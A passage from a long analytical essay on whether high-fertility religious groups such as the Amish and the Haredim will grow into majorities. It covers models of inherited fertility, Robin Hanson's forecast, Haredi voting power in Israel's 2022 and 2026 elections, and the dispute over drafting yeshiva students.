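No single cause fits all of these cases. Some of the groups left farming, but the Hutterites did not. Rising house prices may matter in Utah, but they cannot explain the Hutterites, whose colonies provide the housing. The blogger Kevin Drum, in *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, thinks high fertility only requires keeping women at home and poorly educated. Saudi Arabia is strong evidence against this. Juniewicz describes its laws requiring women to have a male guardian's permission for work, travel and medical care, and its 1975 ban on oral contraceptives. Its birth rate still fell steadily and is now at or below replacement level. Haredi women average more than six children, although 81% of them have jobs.

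In most of the groups, a member could have a small family and remain a full member. A Quebecer with one child still spoke French, and an Israeli Muslim with two was still a Muslim. Retention stayed high in both groups while births fell sharply, so high retention does not by itself keep families large. Among the Amish and the Haredim, the customs that hold the group together, such as early marriage within the group and respect for parents of many children, also raise births. This explains the pattern only partly, because it would have predicted that Hutterite families would keep having ten children.

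Birth rates can fall much faster than a group can grow into a majority. Quebec's rate halved in little more than a decade, while the Amish would need six or seven generations of high births to become a majority. Of the groups described here, only the Amish have averaged more than five children per woman for a century and still do. The Haredim averaged 4.8 in 1955, so their very large families are fairly recent.

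Writers now discuss the Amish and the Haredim because their birth rates did not collapse. Someone choosing in 1955 might have picked French Canadians or Israeli Muslims with equally good reason, but birth rates in both groups later fell. The continued growth of the Amish and the Haredim is therefore little evidence of how often high birth rates last.

### Will inherited fertility raise birth rates again?

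Some researchers think births will recover even if no particular group keeps its large families, because people who want many children leave more descendants than people who don't. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this idea into the United Nations' population forecasts. Collins is the reviewer of Kaufmann's book, and Lionel Page is an economist. The United Nations assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced that average with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change under selection:

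rise per generation = heritability × (average family size among children − average family size among women)

The average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has, because large families contain more children. Suppose five women have one child each and five have three. The average woman has two children, but 15 of the 20 children grow up in families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. If heritability, the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes, is 0.3, the next generation of women would have an average of 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 children.

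Most estimates of the heritability of fertility from studies of twins and relatives fall between 0.2 and 0.4 in countries where birth rates have already fallen. Collins and Page used 0.3, which raised their projection of world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman and of world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. They put the chance that world population will stabilise this century below 5%.

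Their result depends on how they spread children across families. They used a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, in which the gap between the two averages is always exactly one child. This makes fertility in low-fertility countries rise by 0.3 children each generation, or 0.05 every five years, whatever its present level. That adds 0.85 children over the 17 five-year steps to the end of the century, nearly all of the rise they project for Europe, to 2.46.

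Birth rates have so far fallen instead. The American rate fell from about 2.1 births per woman in the late 2000s to 1.62 in 2023. On their assumptions, selection would have added about 0.15 over those 15 years, so other forces must have lowered the rate by around 0.6, four times as much. Part of that drop may be temporary, since women are having children later.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that family size runs in families but that this does not guarantee growth. Culture, money and contraception affect how many children people choose to have. In the example of the ten women, the outcome depends heavily on whether such forces keep pushing births down. Selection adds 0.15 children per generation in both columns of the table, but in the second column cultural change also takes away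 0.3.

| Generation | Births per woman, no cultural change | Births per woman, cultural change of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 1.55 |

Inheritance is the same in both columns. Collins and Page explicitly assume that no new shock or lifestyle will lower births further. Arenberg and colleagues think past experience makes that assumption unlikely to hold. Births were falling in all but two of the 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries they studied. Within India, births were falling in all 16 groups of women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, among both churchgoers and others.

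Arenberg and colleagues also built a model in which women belong to a high-fertility or a low-fertility type, and daughters usually but not always take after their mothers. If low-fertility women never have high-fertility daughters, the high-fertility type, like any group losing members, grows only if the number of daughters per woman multiplied by the share who keep the type is more than 1. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of the daughters stay the same type. The product is 0.96, so the type would shrink by 4% a generation, although its women have more than enough children to replace themselves. If a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women, who have 0.33 daughters each, switch to the high-fertility type, that type eventually makes up about three-quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

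The first part of this argument does not currently affect the Amish or the Haredim, because the product is above 2.5 for both. Members leaving could stop their growth only if births fell very far. The next table gives the thresholds, using today's retention and their neighbours' current birth rates. The last row sets the ceiling share to one half, which gives neighbours' births ÷ (2 × retention − 1).

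| | Amish | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman now | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Births at which the group stops growing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Births at which its share stops rising | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Births below which it cannot become a majority | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The Haredim need a higher birth rate than the Amish to gain share, because other Israelis have about 2.4 children per woman and other Americans about 1.6. Both groups are well above every threshold for gaining share. But birth rates in Quebec and Utah each fell from above four to below two, so the Haredim and the Amish could also fall to their thresholds. Even a group just above its threshold would gain share so slowly that any projected date for a majority would be meaningless.

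Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. In their model, children inherit a preference for large or small families but copy their way of life from the people around them. They assume that 80% of people begin with a hidden preference for small families, as Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Births stay high as long as nobody has a small family for others to copy. Once a small-family way of life appears, it spreads quickly and births collapse. People who still want large families then have more descendants, and births recover after several generations.

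In this model, fertility stays low only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing at a high rate, each attracting some of the people the last one missed. Kaufmann's comparison with DDT should therefore also allow for insects that resist one pesticide but die from the next. Collins and Page list past changes that could have worked this way, including women's paid work, higher incomes and better contraception. They argue that the families still growing today have already withstood all of these, so only a different kind of change could lower their birth rates.

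The evidence on whether family size is inherited is mixed. In Denmark, people born in 1968–69 who had four or more siblings were 8.8% of their age group but had 15.1% of its children by the end of 1994. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that, after allowing for social background, the link between parents' and children's family size was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. French couples began to limit their families earlier than almost anyone, so selection has had longer to work there, yet French births remain below replacement level. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* used data from 40 developing countries and found that the similarity in family size between mothers and daughters first speeds up a fall in births and later slows it. On this evidence, selection probably resists the decline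 in births, but nobody has yet seen it reverse one in a whole country.

For the Amish and the Haredim, genes matter less than whether the group's customs survive. If birth rates recovered across the whole population, these groups' share would grow more slowly, because the growth gap would narrow.

### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses the same facts to make a forecast in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*. He expects an economic decline lasting several centuries and a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years. He then expects groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews to repopulate the world and discard many of its present values. His forecast makes exceptions if human-level AI or much longer lifespans come first.

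Hanson's first premise is that world population will fall, and most demographers agree. Geruso and Spears (2023) write that the whole field expects the decline to begin within the lives of children born today, and that it may then be fast. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan expects selection to end the decline soon. Hanson answers, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, that selection did not save the Greek and Roman empires during their long declines and has not appeared in recent centuries of falling births, so it would be suspicious if it took effect now, though he accepts that it might.

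The ancient comparison is weak. Recent work suggests that the Roman population was roughly stable and that only the elite limited their families. Before modern contraception, how much a married couple wanted children also had less effect on how many they had, so selection for that desire was weaker. One of the two researchers behind the heritability paper replied to Hanson that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture can keep outweighing an effect that builds up with every generation. The model by Kolk and colleagues gives one possible explanation, and it fits recent decades better than a rebound does.

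His second premise is that innovation will stall. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson argues that a shrinking economy loses advantages of scale and that innovation falls roughly in proportion to the economy, or faster, because populations age and each further discovery is harder to make. He needs this premise because Amish-like groups reject much new technology, and they lose little by doing so when little of it appears.

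Economists who treat growth as a product of research would agree that fewer people means fewer ideas. But only a small share of people do research, so training more researchers could offset the decline for a long time. Existing technology would also survive a pause in innovation. A society that kept its tractors, hospitals and power stations would still be far more productive than one that refused them, and the Amish now buy medical care and manufactured goods from such a society. Hanson concedes that the Amish would have trouble running an entire economy and defending themselves.

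His third premise is that insular, fertile groups will replace the present culture "like how Christians outbred the rest of the Roman Empire". Readers of Drum's post objected that Christianity spread by persuading outsiders, and arithmetic supports them. If there were 5,000 Christians in the year 50 and six million, a tenth of the empire, when Constantine came to favour them around 312, their numbers grew by 2.7% a year, doubling every generation. So many children died in the ancient world that women needed five or six births to replace the population. Doubling through births alone would have taken ten or more per woman, so most of the growth must have come from converts. The Amish have hardly any converts, so Christian growth in Rome is a poor guide to theirs.

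The Amish have their own record of sustained growth, having doubled about every 20 years for over a century. Together, the Amish and the world's Haredim number about 2.5 million, or 0.03% of humanity. If they kept growing three percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they would reach half of the world's population in about 270 years, which is consistent with Hanson's figure of several centuries.

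Drum thinks such groups cannot stay insular as they grow: "If they stay insular they stay small. If they don't their fertility goes down." Hanson agrees that insularity is crucial and rare. He thinks world culture has absorbed whole nations that seemed distinct, and that only a few groups have escaped it in recent centuries. He expects some of these groups to follow the Mormons, who came too close to the surrounding culture and took on its birth rates.

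The Haredim already fit Drum's rule poorly. They number over a million in Israel, about one person in eight, and still have six children per woman. As their population has grown, the Amish have kept their communities small by dividing congregations and founding new settlements. A reader of Hanson's blog doubted that this could continue, because 300 million Amish could not live in small rural communities. There is indeed too little land for that. The reply was that mixing with outsiders threatens the Amish more than living in towns does, and that with a larger share of the population they could build their own towns.

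That reply is partly right. If people met at random, a member of a group with 1% of the population would meet outsiders 99 times in 100, and a member of a group with half the population would meet them half the time. A growing group could therefore find isolation easier. But a majority cannot leave medicine, engineering and government to its neighbours, as a small minority can. Some of its members would have to train for that work, which for now mostly means studying with outsiders and using their technology. The Haredim have already moved partway towards this kind of contact. More of them have jobs than in 2002, and 69% use the internet. Their birth rate has fallen by about 15% since 2003, but the fall has levelled off, so contact may have lowered births without starting a collapse.

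People leaving the Amish and the Haredim would slow the rise Hanson foresees but probably not prevent it, since the ceiling share for both groups is well above half at present birth rates. He worries more that the shrinking majority will use its power to force its own culture on these groups, which could lower their birth rates too. He would rather win their goodwill, and proposes working out which parts of present knowledge they would value by their own standards and making them simple and cheap enough to adopt piece by piece.

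The largest obstacle to the forecast is that the groups must keep the same customs for two or three centuries, through changes that nobody can now describe. Hanson himself doubts that cultures keep their character for that long. He thinks the customs of large societies drift away from whatever once made them successful, and he expects the same to happen to the Amish or the Haredim if they take over, unless they are better than the present majority at limiting change. If he is right, the drift could also begin while they are still a growing minority.

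## Does a larger share of people bring a larger share of influence?

A forecast of a group's size is also a forecast of its influence only if its influence per member stays the same. If a group grows by 15% while its influence per member falls by 37%, its total influence falls by 28%. That is roughly what happened to the Haredim between the 2022 and 2026 elections, measured by seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

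### Why voters lag behind residents

Haredim make up a smaller share of voting-age Israelis than of residents because they are much younger than other Israelis. On the higher estimate, they are 14.3% of residents. Of every 100 Israelis, 69 are 20 or older, and about 6.1 of those are Haredi, so Haredim are 8.9% of adults. On the lower estimate, they are 12.9% of residents and 8% of adults. Counting from 18, the voting age, hardly changes the result.

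A separate count in Ben-Yehuda's *Elections* put the number of eligible Haredi voters at about 600,000. The votes cast and the turnout in 2022 imply an electorate of about 6.75 million, so the Haredi share is again 8.9%.

By the odds formula, at today's age structures, the odds that an adult is Haredi are about 0.59 times the odds for a resident of any age. The Haredim need about 20 years to make up that difference with a growth gap of 2.6 percentage points a year, and about 30 years with a gap of 1.8 points. If they reached half of the population with the same age structure, they would be only about 37% of adults.

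### How votes became seats

Two parties represent most Haredim. United Torah Judaism (UTJ) is an alliance of Litvak and Hasidic factions, and Shas is the party of the Sephardi Haredim. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Voting Patterns of Jews in the 2022 Elections by Religious Self-Definition* pooled 20 surveys and found that 86% of Haredi voters chose one of the two, 58% UTJ and 28% Shas. The Jerusalem Post's *Election results show haredi public voted overwhelmingly for their parties* put the figure at 89% in 2021 and about 90% in 2019. Among secular Jews, the most popular party won only 39% of the vote.

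Haredim also voted at a higher rate than other Israelis. UTJ received 280,000 votes in 2022. If nearly all of them came from Haredim and made up 58% of the Haredi vote, about 480,000 Haredim voted, or 80% of those eligible. National turnout was 70.6%, according to INSS's *The Israeli Electorate from the Perspective of the 2022 Elections* (2022). Haredi turnout was high even though two factions, the Jerusalem Faction and the Edah Haredit, refuse to vote on principle. Ben-Yehuda estimates that they make up 12% of UTJ's potential voters.

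| Step, 2022 | Share of the Israeli total |
|---|---|
| Haredim among residents | 12–13% |
| Haredim among eligible voters | 8.9% |
| Haredim among people who voted | 10.1% |
| Votes that Haredim gave to Shas and UTJ | 8.7% |
| All votes for Shas and UTJ | 14.1% |
| Seats for Shas and UTJ | 15% |

High turnout added about a point to the Haredi share, but the 14% who voted for other parties took more than a point away, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The big gain came from voters who are not Haredi. By Ben-Yehuda's count, about 200,000 Haredi adults were not potential UTJ voters. Even if all of them had voted for Shas, nearly half of the party's 393,000 votes would have come from elsewhere, mainly from religious and traditional Jews who shared its Sephardi identity. The last small gain came from the electoral threshold, because parties that fell short of it won no seats and the remaining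 parties divided all the seats among themselves.

In the next table, the vote shares up to 2022 come from Cahaner and Malach.

| Election | Votes for both parties | Shas seats | UTJ seats | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 8.2% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2003 | 12.5% | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 2013 | 14.0% | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| April 2019 | 11.8% | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| 2026 | 10.8% | 6 | 7 | 13 |

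Support for UTJ has grown fairly steadily, as one would expect from Haredi birth rates, but support for Shas has swung widely. Shas won 17 seats in 1999, when the Haredi population was much smaller than it is now. From 2013 to 2022 the two parties' combined vote share barely changed, although the Haredi share of residents kept rising.

### The election of 2026

In the October 2026 election, Shas lost five of its 11 Knesset seats. Its share of the vote fell from 8.25% to 5.26%, and it received about 95,000 fewer votes than in 2022, according to Ynet's *How Netanyahu's bloc gained 83,000 votes but lost 11 Knesset seats*. UTJ gained about 31,700 votes and kept its seven seats, but its share fell from 5.9% to 5.5%.

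The Jerusalem Post's *Shas officials blame draft stance for one of party's worst-ever defeats* (2026) suggested that Shas, whose voters have so many children, could have expected 12 or even 13 seats. That estimate is slightly high, because a growth gap of 2.6 points over four years turns 11 seats into 12 at most, and only if the party's non-Haredi supporters increase just as fast. Party officials blamed the defeat on Shas's hard line against drafting Haredi men, which had alienated voters whose own sons serve.

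Shas's support fell most sharply among those voters. Shorouk News' *نتائج الانتخابات الإسرائيلية تظهر تراجع قوة الحريديم بالكنيست الجديد*, citing Haaretz, reports that the party's share of the vote fell from 15.4% to 8.9% across ten outlying towns with many observant Jews. But its vote also dropped by about 26% in Haredi strongholds such as Bnei Brak and Beitar Illit, so the loss of outsiders does not fully explain the decline.

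Two new Haredi parties challenged the established ones, one representing draft evaders and the other working Haredim who want more integration. *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses* (Freid, 2026) reported that, with most votes counted, each had only about 9,000 of the roughly 184,000 needed to enter the Knesset. Both complained of intimidation and of ballot slips disappearing from polling stations. The threshold gives dissenters a further reason to stay with the established parties, because a vote for a small breakaway list is usually wasted. Still, if most of these roughly 18,500 voters had chosen UTJ, its vote would have grown by about 18% in four years, slightly faster than the Haredi population.

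Higher national turnout hurt the Haredi parties more than the breakaways did. On election day, Israel National News' *Haredi parties fear losing seats as turnout surges nationwide* (2026) described emergency operations to bring the parties' supporters to the polls. The number of people who voted rose by 19% while the electorate grew by 5.4%, which implies national turnout of about 80%, the level estimated for Haredim four years earlier. The Haredi parties' earlier advantage had depended on other Israelis not voting. National turnout averaged 78.8% in elections between 1973 and 1999, according to INSS, so the low turnout of 2021 and 2022 may have been the exception.

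The Arab parties show how quickly influence per head can change. Their vote rose by more than 63% in four years, from 511,000 to 835,000, and their seats from 10 to 19. About four of the nine extra seats came from ending a split that had left one Arab party below the threshold in 2022. Most of the rest came from higher turnout. Births would have taken at least a generation to produce such a change.

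### A place in coalitions

No party has ever won a majority in the Knesset, so governments are coalitions. A party is pivotal if the coalition would lose its majority without it. In 2022, Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 64 seats and needed 61. Without the seven seats of United Torah Judaism (UTJ), a Haredi party, it would have had 57. UTJ, with 6% of the seats in the Knesset, could therefore have brought down the government, just as Netanyahu's own party, Likud, could have with 27%.

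A pivotal party can demand the most when it could credibly join either side. The Times of Israel's *Election aftermath is testing Haredi parties’ bond with Netanyahu* reports that Shas joined Yitzhak Rabin's Labor-led government in 1992 and Ehud Olmert's centrist one in 2006, while UTJ stayed out of both. Since 2009 the two parties have entered or left governments together, and over the past decade they have become firmly part of Netanyahu's camp. A party that will work with only one prime minister can still threaten to leave his government, but it can't credibly threaten to join a rival's.

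The 2026 election gave the Haredi parties an alternative to Netanyahu. His bloc won 53 seats, the bloc led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot won 48, and two Arab-led parties won 19 (The Indian Express, *Israel election results 2026*, 2026). Two of the parties in Eisenkot's bloc had pledged not to depend on Arab parties. With UTJ he would have 55 seats, and with Shas as well he would have exactly the 61 needed for a majority (Karmel, *Eisenkot aiming to swear in government before mandate expires Sunday*).

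Eisenkot campaigned against exempting yeshiva students from the draft, then negotiated with UTJ over its demand to keep the exemption. Yeshiva World News' *EIZENKOT GOVERNMENT TAKES SHAPE* (2026) reported that his planned cabinet reserved five ministries for the Haredi parties. The talks were still unresolved on 2 December, according to Khaleej Times' *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand* (2026). The Haredi parties had five fewer seats than before, but each seat may have carried more influence because both candidates for prime minister wanted their support. If both Haredi parties ended up in opposition, each seat would carry much less.

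Haredi parties have had more influence over public money when they were in government. In 2003 Shas and UTJ had 16 seats but were outside the coalition and could not stop the cut in child allowances. At the beginning of 2023 they returned to government with 18 seats. Over the next year the number of students in yeshivas and in kollels, where married men study, rose by 8.5%, the Israel Democracy Institute found. This was the largest increase since 2015 and more than twice the growth rate of the Haredi population. Cahaner and Malach think that more state support probably explains the 83% rise in student numbers between 2013 and 2023. Students could also defer military service for as long as they studied, which may explain part of the rise.

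Courts can reverse such gains. In 2024 the High Court ruled that the state could not fund yeshivas for students legally required to enlist. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates the loss at NIS 650 million (about $200 million) a year, according to The Times of Israel. Senior rabbis have been raising money abroad to replace the funding, and smaller yeshivas have struggled. The Haredi parties were in government when the court ruled but failed to pass a law restoring the old arrangement.

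### Votes without earnings

Influence also comes from wealth and income, and the Haredim have much less of both per head than other Israelis. Among people aged 25 to 66, 54% of Haredi men work, compared with about 87% of other Jewish men. Haredi men who work earn 49% as much as other Jewish men who work, down from 76% in 2003. Shorter hours explain some of the difference (36.5 a week, compared with 45), but Haredi men also earn about 40% less per hour. Counting men without jobs as earning nothing, the average Haredi man of working age earns about 30% as much as the average for other Jewish men.

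Haredi households pay about NIS 1,470 a month in income tax, national insurance and health contributions, about a third of the NIS 4,500 that other Jewish households pay. Haredi households have almost twice as many members, so they pay about a sixth as much per person.

These figures understate what the community can do with its money. Cahaner and Malach find that 89% of Haredi adults give to community causes, compared with 61% of other Jews, and 40% volunteer, compared with 23%. The Jerusalem Post reports that three-quarters of Haredim own a home, a slightly higher share than among other Jews. But only 11% of Haredim save in the capital market, compared with 28% of other Jews. Shared loan funds and charity help families through crises but give the group little say over companies or investment.

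Malach and colleagues asked what would happen to Israel's economy by 2050, when they expect Haredim to be 22% of the population. They considered one scenario in which Haredi schooling and work stay as they are and another in which both converge with those of other Jews. Tercatin reports the results.

| | Today | 2050, present patterns | 2050, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 78.1% | 75.8% | 79% |
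| Pupils eligible for a matriculation certificate | 71% | 61.5% | 83.6% |

The study estimates the difference between the scenarios at more than 10% of GDP per head, or about NIS 160 billion for an economy the size of Israel's in 2023. This is income that Israel would fail to gain, though some headlines reported it as a fall of 10%. GDP per head could still be higher than today's. If it grew by 1.5% a year with convergence, it would be 45% higher after 25 years, and a tenth less than that would still be about 31% above today's level.

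Employment explains less than half of the gap. Raising the employment rate from 75.8% to 79% adds 4% to the number of workers, so most of the rest must come from differences in output per worker. Schooling changes much more between the scenarios than employment does. Its effect is large because by then Haredim would be about a third of high-school pupils, judging by the gap between the two matriculation rates.

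The loss would be nearer 9% than 10% if the Haredi share reached only 19% in 2050, as in Regev and Miletzky's highest scenario. The 10% estimate is also based on the assumption that Haredim who completed the same schooling as other Jews would find equally productive work. Closing the gaps in schooling and productivity might take longer than 25 years, because someone who leaves school without mathematics or English in 2030 will still be in the workforce in 2050.

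A group can therefore gain votes while the economy that supports it weakens. If the state keeps its net support for each Haredi constant, a rise in the Haredi share of the population from 12.9% to 22% increases the cost to each other Israeli by about 90%, because the number of Haredim per other Israeli rises from 0.148 to 0.282. More votes help the Haredi parties defend the support, but each taxpayer also has more reason to oppose it.

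A group's size could change what it wants. Imagine a subsidy that gives the group's members NIS 20 in total and costs the country NIS 100 in lost output, spread evenly over everyone. A group with 13% of the population gains 20 and loses 13. At 22% it loses 22 and would do better without the subsidy. The turning point in this example is 20%, but it would be higher for the Haredim because their households earn and pay less than others.

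There is little sign of such a change so far. Malach told The Times of Israel that the Haredi parties want "maximum autonomy and minimum regulation and maximum state support". Employment among Haredi men rose after the 2003 cuts and stalled from about 2016, so it has depended more on the terms of state support than on the group's growing size.

### The Amish and the uses of exemption

The Amish are growing in the same way but make almost no attempt to govern. Their churches teach members to keep apart from worldly power, including the use of force to uphold the law, so Amish people very rarely hold public office beyond minor local posts. Many also do not vote. Donald Kraybill and Kyle Kopko estimated that, after a Republican registration drive in 2004, about one in five eligible Amish adults in the Lancaster settlement was registered and about 13% voted in the presidential election.

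Pennsylvania is one of the most closely contested American states, so its Amish could decide a close election there if they chose to. The state has more than 90,000 Amish, about half of them adults. If they all voted at the Lancaster rate, they would cast about 6,000 votes, and at the estimated Haredi rate of 80%, about 36,000. The 2016 presidential margin there was about 44,000 votes. Nationally the Amish are far too few to matter, and the American system has no equivalent of a seven-seat party bargaining over a cabinet.

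The Amish have nevertheless won a good deal from the state, mostly exemptions from its requirements and programs. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Yoder* let their children leave school after eighth grade. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of groups like theirs from Social Security, the public pension system, because the Amish care for their own elderly and regard insurance as a lack of trust in God. In *United States v. Lee* (1982) the Supreme Court refused to extend that exemption to an Amish employer, but Congress extended it to such employers in 1988.

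These requests cost other people little, since a family outside the pension system pays nothing in and takes nothing out. The Amish won them through goodwill, without needing a voting bloc. The same approach would work less well for a group that made up a fifth of the country, because exempting that many workers from a tax could unbalance the system.

The Amish are in a stronger economic position than the Haredim. Nearly all Amish men work, and families have put their earnings into farms and small businesses in a growing number of counties. This can make them important employers, customers and landowners in a rural county, which gives local officials reason to accommodate buggies on the roads or workshops on farms. But their wealth gives them independence more than power over others, because it is spread over tens of thousands of households, many of which need it to settle their children,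 and because church rules discourage the large corporations through which other rich Americans exercise power.

### From numbers to control

Neither group has everything it would need to run a country. Amish adults can vote, act together and support themselves, but they do not want to govern. If that didn't change, even an Amish majority might leave government to others, though it would almost inevitably determine the country's taxes and schools by default.

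The Haredim vote and usually act together, but they have limited interest in governing. For decades UTJ politicians preferred posts as deputy ministers to full places in the cabinet, to avoid sharing responsibility for all its decisions. Their parties have concentrated on yeshivas, religious law, housing and welfare, and have let others run the army and the economy. That works for a coalition partner with 13 seats, but a Haredi majority of 61 would have to find the soldiers, engineers and tax revenue itself, or persuade the minority to keep providing them.

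A group's numbers also bring it less power when other parties refuse to work with it. The Arab-led parties won six more seats than the Haredi parties in 2026, yet several Jewish parties would not form a government that relied on Arab-led parties. The Haredim have long been acceptable partners to both left and right, partly because their demands were limited and affordable. As the group grows, it becomes harder to keep those demands limited and affordable and to remain acceptable to both sides.

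## Are demographic shifts in power peaceful?

One group can outgrow another without anyone using force, but its growth can still lead to conflict over how much power it should have. People whose share of the population is shrinking can see it happening, and they may resist long before they are outnumbered. They may also reject the result, either by fighting or by writing rules that stop votes and offices from shifting with population.

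The Haredim are the best current test of whether demographic shifts in power are peaceful, because their growth has already led to a long dispute with other Israelis over military service.

### An exemption for 400 students

Israel drafts most Jewish men and women at 18. The exemption for yeshiva students began as a small political concession. In 1947 David Ben-Gurion, who then led the Jews in Palestine, wanted them to present a united front to a visiting United Nations commission. According to the Arizona Jewish Post, he made several promises to the Haredi organisation Agudath Israel, one of which, in early 1948, excused yeshiva students from conscription. The Library of Congress' *Israel* (2024) dates the policy to 1949, when Ben-Gurion, by then prime minister and defence minister, exempted about 400 students. The Holocaust had destroyed the great yeshivas of Europe, and 400 men made little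 difference to the army.

By 2024 the exemption covered 63,000 students, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *A Sharp, Unequivocal, and Unanimous Supreme Court Decision to Draft Haredim*. Population growth explains only part of that increase. Regev and Miletzky estimate that Haredim were 2.6% of Israelis in 1948, which would mean there were about 23,000 of them then and about 57 times as many now. If the same proportion of Haredim claimed the exemption today as in 1948, it would cover about 23,000 students. The rest of the increase came from wider use. Full-time study became the normal path for young Haredi men, and in 1977 Menachem Begin's government, which needed Agudath Israel's votes, removed the annual limit on new exemptions.

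Israeli courts tolerated draft deferments for Haredi students while the numbers were small. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The “People’s Army”?* reports that the courts accepted none of the early petitions against the deferments, but that their attitude changed once the number passed 25,000 in the mid-1990s. In 1998, with 30,000 students deferring service, the High Court ruled that the defence minister could not exempt them on his own authority and that the Knesset would have to pass a law.

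The Knesset has not yet passed a lasting law on draft exemptions for yeshiva students. It passed the Tal Law in 2002, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 by six votes to three. The Jewish Chronicle noted that critics had long complained that the law changed very little. The Knesset passed a second law in 2015, which the court struck down in 2017 by eight votes to one. According to The Forward's *Israeli Supreme Court Revokes Law Giving More Yeshiva Students Draft Exemptions*, the court called the law "unconstitutional" and "disproportionate" and said that it "harms equality". The government obtained several extensions, but the last legal basis for the exemption ran out in 2023. In June 2024 nine judges ruled unanimously that the state had to draft yeshiva students like anyone else.

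The inequality the judges objected to had existed since 1949. What had changed was the number of people on each side of it.

### The burden on everyone else

Malach and colleagues, as reported by Tercatin, find that Haredim are 23.5% of Israelis designated for military service and expect the share to reach 25% in 2030, 33% in 2040 and 40% in 2050. These shares are much higher than the Haredi share of the population because Haredim are young and the army does not draft most Arab citizens. The 2040 figure is fairly safe because people who turn 18 that year were born in 2022, and Regev and Miletzky separately count Haredim as about 31% of Jewish children under five. The 2050 figure is less certain because it depends on children not yet born.

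If no Haredim served and the army needed the same total amount of service, each of the others would have to serve 1/(1 − 0.235), or 1.31, times as much as under an equal draft. With a Haredi share of 40%, each would have to serve 1.67 times as much. The extra burden would grow from 31% to 67% in 25 years, although each Haredi student would be asking for the same exemption his grandfather received.

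The war that followed Hamas's attack of October 2023 made this burden visible. Israel called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, many repeatedly. The army wants about 12,000 more recruits, while an estimated 72,000 to 80,000 Haredi men aged 18 to 24 are eligible and have not enlisted. About 13,000 more reach draft age each year. The Jerusalem Post reported that only 3,060 graduates of Haredi schools enlisted in 2024, almost the same number as a decade earlier, so the rate of enlistment has fallen. More than half of those recruits joined ordinary units, which suggests that many had already left Haredi life. In a survey summarised in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Ultra-Orthodox*, 68% of Israelis opposed an exemption law, as did 60% of Likud voters, whose party led the government trying to pass one.

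Haredi leaders fear that the draft will expose young men to the modern world and end the community's way of life, according to KEDT's *Israeli Supreme Court rules that the military must begin drafting ultra-Orthodox men* (2024). Most people who leave Haredi society do so by 25, so service would fall in the years when leaving is already most common.

Military service could slow Haredi growth substantially. At 6.2 births per woman and 86.5% retention, the Haredim multiply by about 2.7 each generation. If service cut retention to 70%, that would fall to about 2.2, slowing growth by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. The 70% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured what a general draft would do. Today's Haredi recruits are a poor guide because so many had drifted away before they enlisted. Still, the argument over military service is also about retention, on which the group's future share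 depends.

### Rulings without recruits

The 2024 ruling changed the law, but behaviour changed much more slowly. By early June 2025 the army had issued 19,000 summonses. Only 996 men reported to induction centres, and the army conscripted 232 of them.

In November 2025 the court ordered the government to produce an effective enforcement plan within 45 days, but it did not. In April 2026, according to JNS's *Yeshivah or the army?*, the judges set deadlines for making housing and childcare benefits conditional on compliance with the draft, and told the police to help the army enforce it. The court was now doing work that normally belongs to ministers. The Israel Democracy Institute asked whether Israel was at risk of a constitutional crisis or already in one.

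Meanwhile, the coalition, which depended on the Haredi parties, was trying to restore the exemption. Its main bill set low enlistment targets and let any Haredi man defer service until he became permanently exempt at 26, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Bismuth Outline for the Draft Exemption Law*. After nearly 90 committee meetings over two years, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the bill aside in 2026.

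He then tried a narrower measure. On 14 July 2026 the Knesset voted 58–54 to suspend arrests of full-time yeshiva students who ignored the draft, and the court froze the law the next day. The government boycotted the court's hearing on the case in protest, and the rabbinical council that guides Shas denied that the court had authority to rule on the question, according to JNS's *High Court extends order against law blocking arrests of Haredi students*.

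On 3 September the court annulled the law. All nine judges objected to the way the Knesset had passed it, and eight also found that it violated equality. The government had claimed that arrests caused unrest and discouraged enlistment. Noam Sohlberg, who wrote the main opinion, found no evidence for this and noted that the state had arrested only 219 Haredi men since January 2025, about 0.3% of those obliged to serve. Sohlberg also warned, according to Sharon's *High Court annuls Haredi draft-dodger arrest ban as unconstitutional violation of equality*, that a party might next demand that the state stop collecting taxes from its supporters.

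Haredi protesters clashed with police as their old exemption from military service ran out in the spring of 2024, and later arrests of students led to mass demonstrations, some violent. Government lawyers had told the court that forced enlistment would "tear Israeli society apart". So far nobody has taken up arms, and the two sides have fought mainly through petitions, budgets, votes and refusals to report for service.

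### The bargain of December 2026

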